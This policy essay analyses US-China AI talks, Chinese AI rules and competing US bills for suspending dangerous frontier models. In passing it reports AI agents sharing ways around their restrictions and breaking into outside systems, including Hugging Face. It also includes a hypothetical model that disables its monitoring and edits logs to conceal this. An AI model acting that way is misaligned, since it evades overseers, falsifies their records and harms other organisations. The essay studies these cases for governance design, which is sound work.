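Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power lines, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They also cannot reveal a better algorithm that does the same work with fewer chips. Even developers can lose track of what their own systems are doing. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), an opinion article by Imran Khalid, describes OpenAI agents that posted about 18,000 times on a disused German software wiki, sharing ways around their restrictions.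 A foreign intelligence service would find such behaviour even harder to detect.

Nuclear deterrence offers only limited reassurance. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and the attack is usually unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a threat to strike a rival that has not attacked anyone, based on intelligence that may be wrong. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a closer comparison. Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret effort to make bomb material. An attack on a data centre could likewise drive AI development into hiding, and the country attacked might have nuclear weapons.

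Deterrence requires some trust, though less than a treaty. A government has no reason to stop a project if it expects sabotage anyway, so it must trust its rival to hold back in return. Aschenbrenner's plan requires more trust from China, which would have to accept an American promise of non-interference after losing any means of enforcing it. A moratorium requires both sides to trust inspectors with some of their most valuable commercial and military secrets.

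The evidence on lead time counts against Aschenbrenner's argument. A lead may shrink through distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. It found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated versions of this method, partly to make up for American limits on their access to chips. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

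Guarding model weights does not stop distillation, because distillation needs only the model's answers. A company can look for suspicious accounts or close its model to the public, but closing it would also mean losing most of its customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimated in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making advanced chips. Even if he is right, a lead in chips won't automatically produce an equally long lead in models.

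Events since 2024 have also weakened one of the critics' arguments. Some of them thought powerful AI would take much longer without a government project because of the cost. Private companies have paid for rapid progress anyway, so avoiding nationalist language would not have stopped the race between firms. The critics are more convincing about governments. They showed how the fear of losing can make any lead seem too small to allow slowing down, but they offered no reliable way to make great powers fear AI more than each other.

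Deterrence might discourage a large, visible project aimed at military dominance. It would do little to prevent failures like those in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organizations during ordinary tests. No government had ordered those break-ins, and the threat of a foreign attack would not have fixed the faulty tests.

### Safety and security in one Chinese word

Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It can describe a safe aircraft, a secure password or the security of the state, so a Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may be using the word in any of these senses. Chinese officials also speak of coordinating "development and security", a formula that became prominent in national planning around 2020. Both goals matter under this formula, but it doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

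China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms.

A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks to check for, starting with violations of socialist values, then discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit keeps the product useful, since a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing nearly everything.

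Concern for economic growth also influenced these rules. An April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts organizations that develop or use models without offering them to the Chinese public. That exemption makes sense if the main worry is what citizens may read, but it leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because a model could escape from a company's internal tests before the public had used it.

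Chinese guidance gives loss of control more weight than China's binding rules do. The AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 by a national standards committee, warned that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and compete with humans for control. The second version, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles. It also covers the misuse of AI to develop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework carries no penalties of its own.

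Security language in China does not necessarily lead to caution either. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued in 2021 that the central government had presented AI as a security matter partly to rally local officials, companies and the public behind its AI plans. This resembles the American habit of pointing to China to justify faster development.

Much of what China requires of companies as AI safety is political control. Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, although the refusals make them less useful. China has no comparable public requirement that developers prove a model will stay under human control. But Chinese law already requires checks on models before the public uses them, which the American and British institutes cannot require. If China's leaders became more worried about loss of control, they could add tests for it to the existing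 checks.

### Talks in the middle of a rivalry

Talks between the United States and China partly test whether rivalry prevents cooperation. In 2024 the two governments declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They held no official AI talks after that until Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart them, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Each step towards cooperation in 2026 came with a new dispute.

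| 2026 | Cooperation | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Around the May summit | The leaders agree to restart AI talks | A White House memo accuses Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI |
| September | The countries create an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models |
| November | The leaders agree that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | The United States tightens limits on China's access to advanced chips |

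Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that the memo, by Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, writing that the May summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. Little followed at first. American officials wanted a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate, and hoped for dedicated talks before Xi visited Washington in September. After many delays, the two sides added AI to a meeting about trade instead.

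The distillation dispute escalated in the weeks before that visit. On 8 September three American security agencies accused the six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. China rejected the accusation the next day, having defended distillation as a standard technique in July, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The method is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

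The accusation concerns safety as well as money. A copied model may acquire a skill such as hacking without the original developer's safeguards, and limits on distillation could slow the spread of that skill. But the dispute also draws attention to a foreign culprit, as securitization theory would predict. Khalid points out that neither the wiki episode nor the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer, so stopping every Chinese copy would not have prevented either incident.

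The United States and China reached an agreement in September despite the quarrel. The White House said the countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one still calls it AI. The statements otherwise describe the same commitments: an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another session due in November, and a direct channel for incidents. China called dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

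Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message explaining what happened and how the hospital can stop the agent could prevent retaliation. Both governments would benefit from such a message even if they didn't trust each other much. Their rivalry may even have made a channel for such messages more attractive, because mistakes are more dangerous between enemies than between friends.

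The channel will work less well for incidents the other side hasn't noticed. A government that admits a laboratory has lost control of a new model also reveals that the model exists and what it can do. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Without a definition, officials can withhold the most embarrassing cases.

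By November the agenda had grown. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most direct link between the talks and AI safety, though a rival can also learn from a shared test how to make a model more dangerous. As of early December, neither government appears to have reported that the promised November session took place.

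Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's remarks afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions, a much narrower promise that could allow an autonomous drone or cyberattack if commanders considered it minor. The commitment still goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, if both governments understand it the same way.

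Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions, including on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Armed forces have their own reasons to want commanders in charge of major operations, so neither country gave up much of an advantage by agreeing.

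Countries would have to give up more to agree on slower development. After the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A country that is behind can take Xi's position more easily, since limits on the most advanced models would bind American companies first. Trump also opposes strong regulation at home, so rivalry is probably not the only obstacle.

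The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the September channel much more useful by agreeing that each government must report any model that gets past its developer's controls and reaches outside systems, even if nobody is hurt. This would require each government to disclose failures its rival might otherwise never discover.

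## Which institutional designs protect safety from being traded away?

An agreement between governments to report escaped models depends on each country's ability to find such models and stop them. Several proposals before the US Congress in late 2026 would give somebody that power. They differ on who should have it and how much evidence that person should need to use it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely on the Commerce Department and private auditors it licenses. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the homeland security secretary, while a draft bill Anthropic has circulated would leave the decision to a judge. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned paper from November, would station federal examiners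 inside AI companies.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | November paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | Examiners check safeguards, but nobody has a stated power to halt a model |
| Evidence | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for the first 45 days | An incident that has already happened outside testing | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The model's level on a government hazard scale |
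| Disclosure | Redacted audits and final orders are public; incident reports are confidential | Congress gets a report on each order; companies' submissions stay secret | Auditors tell the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours | The hazard scale, within six months |
| Appeal | A hearing in the department, then the courts | A petition to the secretary, which does not pause the order, then an appeals court | The company can contest the petition in court | None described |
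| Status | Introduced 23 July, then sent to House committees | Introduced 23 July | No sponsor announced; Anthropic has promised to rewrite part | A proposal, not a bill |

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor could see unredacted records and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary, who could suspend its development, sale or internal use. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report need not involve harm, but the government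 can act only on much larger dangers.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower bar, since a model that resists a shutdown instruction or hides an action from its monitors triggers the secretary's powers even if it harms nobody. But the incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face hack began in a security test, so a company could argue that the bill would not cover it. The government could reply that breaking into another company is no longer a test.

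Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would not let any agency suspend a model on its own authority (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that a court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the auditors. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

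An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The best argument for them is probably the company's experience of the Pentagon's supply-risk label and the June export restriction. Judges are harder to pressure than cabinet secretaries. But rules strict enough to stop a government from acting vindictively will also slow down a government that is acting carefully.

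The November paper bases its proposal on controls for nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Civilian, defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. Loss of control would be one of the hazards. Examiners would check the safeguards while a company was still building the model. AI for high-risk military missions would need independent testing, and contractors could be liable for risks they knowingly concealed. The paper includes no procedure for when an examiner wants to stop a model and the company refuses.

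### Choosing an agency by its label

*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) warns that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. The paper, written as Congress argued over who should control frontier AI, mentions the AI Kill Switch Act and a rival bill from Senator John Kennedy that would leave the kill switch in private hands. The FRONTIER Act's supporters do not want AI governance "buried inside the national security apparatus".

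Suppose a model could speed up drug research but sometimes disables its own monitoring. Somebody has to decide how much risk the public should bear for the sake of the drugs. Expertise in computer security is not enough to decide this, but a law that assigns the model to a cybersecurity agency can make the question seem settled. The agency will probably concentrate on what it knows, such as whether thieves could copy the weights. In some cases a cybersecurity agency is the right one to call, such as when a model has found a flaw in a bank's software.

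Rasser proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, enough money, safeguards against capture by the industry it regulates, and a route to mutual recognition of reviews among allies. Critics expect the agency to end up serving that industry or being politicized by whichever party holds power. Rasser replies that capture is already possible without an agency, because in June the government acted on one company's unvalidated claim about another company's models. A standard process would at least apply to every developer.

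That is a good reason not to trust the present arrangement, but it doesn't show that a new agency would do better. Lobbyists who now have to influence several departments would need to influence only one agency. Much depends on how Congress designs the agency, and other industries offer some evidence about which features help.

### Separate regulators and fixed thresholds

Separating the regulator from promoters and users addresses the conflict of interest that compromised the Atomic Energy Commission. The US Interior Department had a similar conflict because its Minerals Management Service leased the seabed for offshore oil, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the department split these jobs among three offices. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found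 that the new safety bureau still had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. Separation removed the conflict of interest but did not make the inspectors better at their job. It can also weaken a regulator's influence, since a small agency has no powerful minister to defend it.

None of the four designs fully separates these roles. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business. The November paper would have defence and intelligence agencies, which are eager users of AI, help set the hazard levels.

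Thresholds fixed in law are supposed to stop officials from finding reasons to wait. During the 1980s American regulators let insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, and their failures eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule that regulators must normally close a bank within 90 days once its capital falls to 2% of its assets. The rule helped less than intended in the 2008 financial crisis, because banks' reported capital often fell only after they were in deep trouble.

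An AI threshold can also measure the wrong thing. The FRONTIER Act counts computing operations, but better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. It also says the secretary "may" suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but doesn't require it.

### Publication and money

CAISI's paused reports showed how easily officials can stop publishing when no law requires them to. A legal duty to disclose can also change companies' behaviour. Since the late 1980s American factories have had to disclose how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and reported releases fell by about 45% over roughly the first decade. But disclosure works better when somebody can check it. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton later compared the reports with readings from air monitors, which did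 not always confirm the large falls.

The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on publication. A developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each audit within 30 days and justify what it removed. Federal or state attorneys general could ask for a review of redactions they thought too broad. But neither House bill would require CAISI to resume its own reports. Publication can also help attackers, and a company that expects bad headlines has a reason to look less carefully for faults.

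Secure funding protects a regulator from politicians who would weaken it through budget cuts rather than abolish it. Industry fees are one source, though an agency that depends on them may come to see the companies as its customers. American drug companies have paid fees for the review of new medicines since 1992, and the money let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers. GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that companies withdrew a larger share of new drugs for safety reasons after the fees began, though that does not prove that faster reviews caused the increase.

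Independent funding cannot protect an agency from its own leaders. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve to keep it out of yearly budget fights, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined the next payment.

The FRONTIER Act provides very little protection of this kind. One critique is fairly titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A single line in the act's definitions creates the under secretary who would run the whole scheme, and the commerce secretary would make the appointment. The only fees the act sets would pay for a register of developers, and it authorizes no other money.

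### Auditors and outside critics

Government testers currently see only what companies agree to show them. A legal right of access would fix that, but outside evaluators also need a reason to be honest. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at randomly selected factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other inspectors to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less.

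Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let developers choose and pay their auditors, as the Gujarat factories originally did. The FRONTIER Act adds licences, rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly GAO report on the auditors' independence. In Anthropic's draft, the auditors certify themselves. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expects them to compete by offering the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price.

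Supporters of private auditing think competition could raise standards. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* predicts that the market will attract former engineers from AI companies and experts from safety institutes, and that each auditor will build a track record. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for licensed private regulators by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic's draft keeps the private auditors but does not require them to be licensed.

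Resident federal examiners, as in the November paper, would avoid the problem of who pays, but they would still need the power and the will to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had noticed serious problems but had not made the bank fix them. Every outsider who can examine a model is also another possible route for theft. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, industry had already objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act.

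Critics who do not depend on the state matter when an agency stops doing its job and nobody inside will admit it. Anthropic's draft is a small example of their influence. Politico published it on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday the company had conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would change it. But Anthropic values its reputation for safety, and the same criticism might not move a company that doesn't.

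State governments are the critics with the most power, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override some of their laws on frontier AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the FRONTIER Act's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups, ranging from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to the Institute for Family Studies, asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, mandatory independent audits, and standards set by the government. Companies would then face different rules in different states, which is a real drawback. Outside critics also slow things down, and some of them will be wrong. Critics need information to be useful, yet both House bills exempt companies' submissions from freedom of information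 requests, at least in part.

### A dangerous model that everybody wants

Northfield, a hypothetical company, has trained a model that should earn $10 billion a year, and the Pentagon has ordered it for cyber operations. Three weeks before the launch, testers ask the model to repair a slow database. In 4 of 200 attempts, the model switches off its monitoring software, finishes the repair and edits the log to hide what it did. Nobody designed the test to provoke this, and the model has harmed no one.

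Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would probably find out about the episode. A developer has 72 hours to report that a model has deceived it to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe and the test was not meant to elicit it. Northfield's lawyers might argue that the risk did not materially increase. Even if they were right, the auditor could read the test records.

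The auditor would then have to judge whether Northfield's safeguards were adequate, which the bill defines as leaving the model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Northfield could argue that enormous sales and a military advantage outweigh a fault that appeared in 2% of attempts and did no damage. This standard lets the auditor accept more danger from a more valuable model.

Suppose the auditor refers the model to the commerce secretary anyway, while the defence secretary wants it delivered on time and investors want it launched. The commerce secretary is free to do nothing, because the bill sets no deadline for answering a referral and does not require a published reason for refusing one. State attorneys general who had opted in would see the referral, but the bill gives them no power to halt the model. This is the weakest point in the design. Requiring the commerce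 secretary to answer each referral publicly within a few days would improve it with little added burden.

The design would protect safety much better if the secretary did act. A suspension takes effect at once, and for up to 45 days courts can lift it only on constitutional grounds. Northfield would lose about $1.2 billion in sales over that time. Ignoring the order would bring a fine of $10 million a day, less than the $27 million a day the model would earn, but anyone who deliberately broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Pentagon might still get its copy, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

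The AI Kill Switch Act would fail sooner. Because Northfield's testers found the behaviour in structured testing, the company would not have to report it and the homeland security secretary could not intervene, so the model would launch on schedule.

After the launch, the AI Kill Switch Act would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act. If the model changed a customer's payroll system and hid the change from its monitors, it would be hard to show that this put more than 50 people or $1 billion at imminent risk, as the FRONTIER Act requires. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, concealment would be enough for the homeland security secretary to order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. That act has no exemption for military customers, but the secretary could still do nothing, and might prefer that to a quarrel with the Pentagon. A judge under Anthropic's draft would be less exposed to that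 pressure, but would hear the case only if the commerce secretary brought it.

Congress could pass both House bills, since one is stronger before a model's release and the other afterwards, but as written they could conflict. A clause in the FRONTIER Act would make it the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would prevent another improvised shutdown like the one in June, provided officials gave catastrophic risk as their reason. It could also stop the homeland security secretary from acting on the most dangerous incidents, unless the AI Kill Switch Act expressly referred to the clause.
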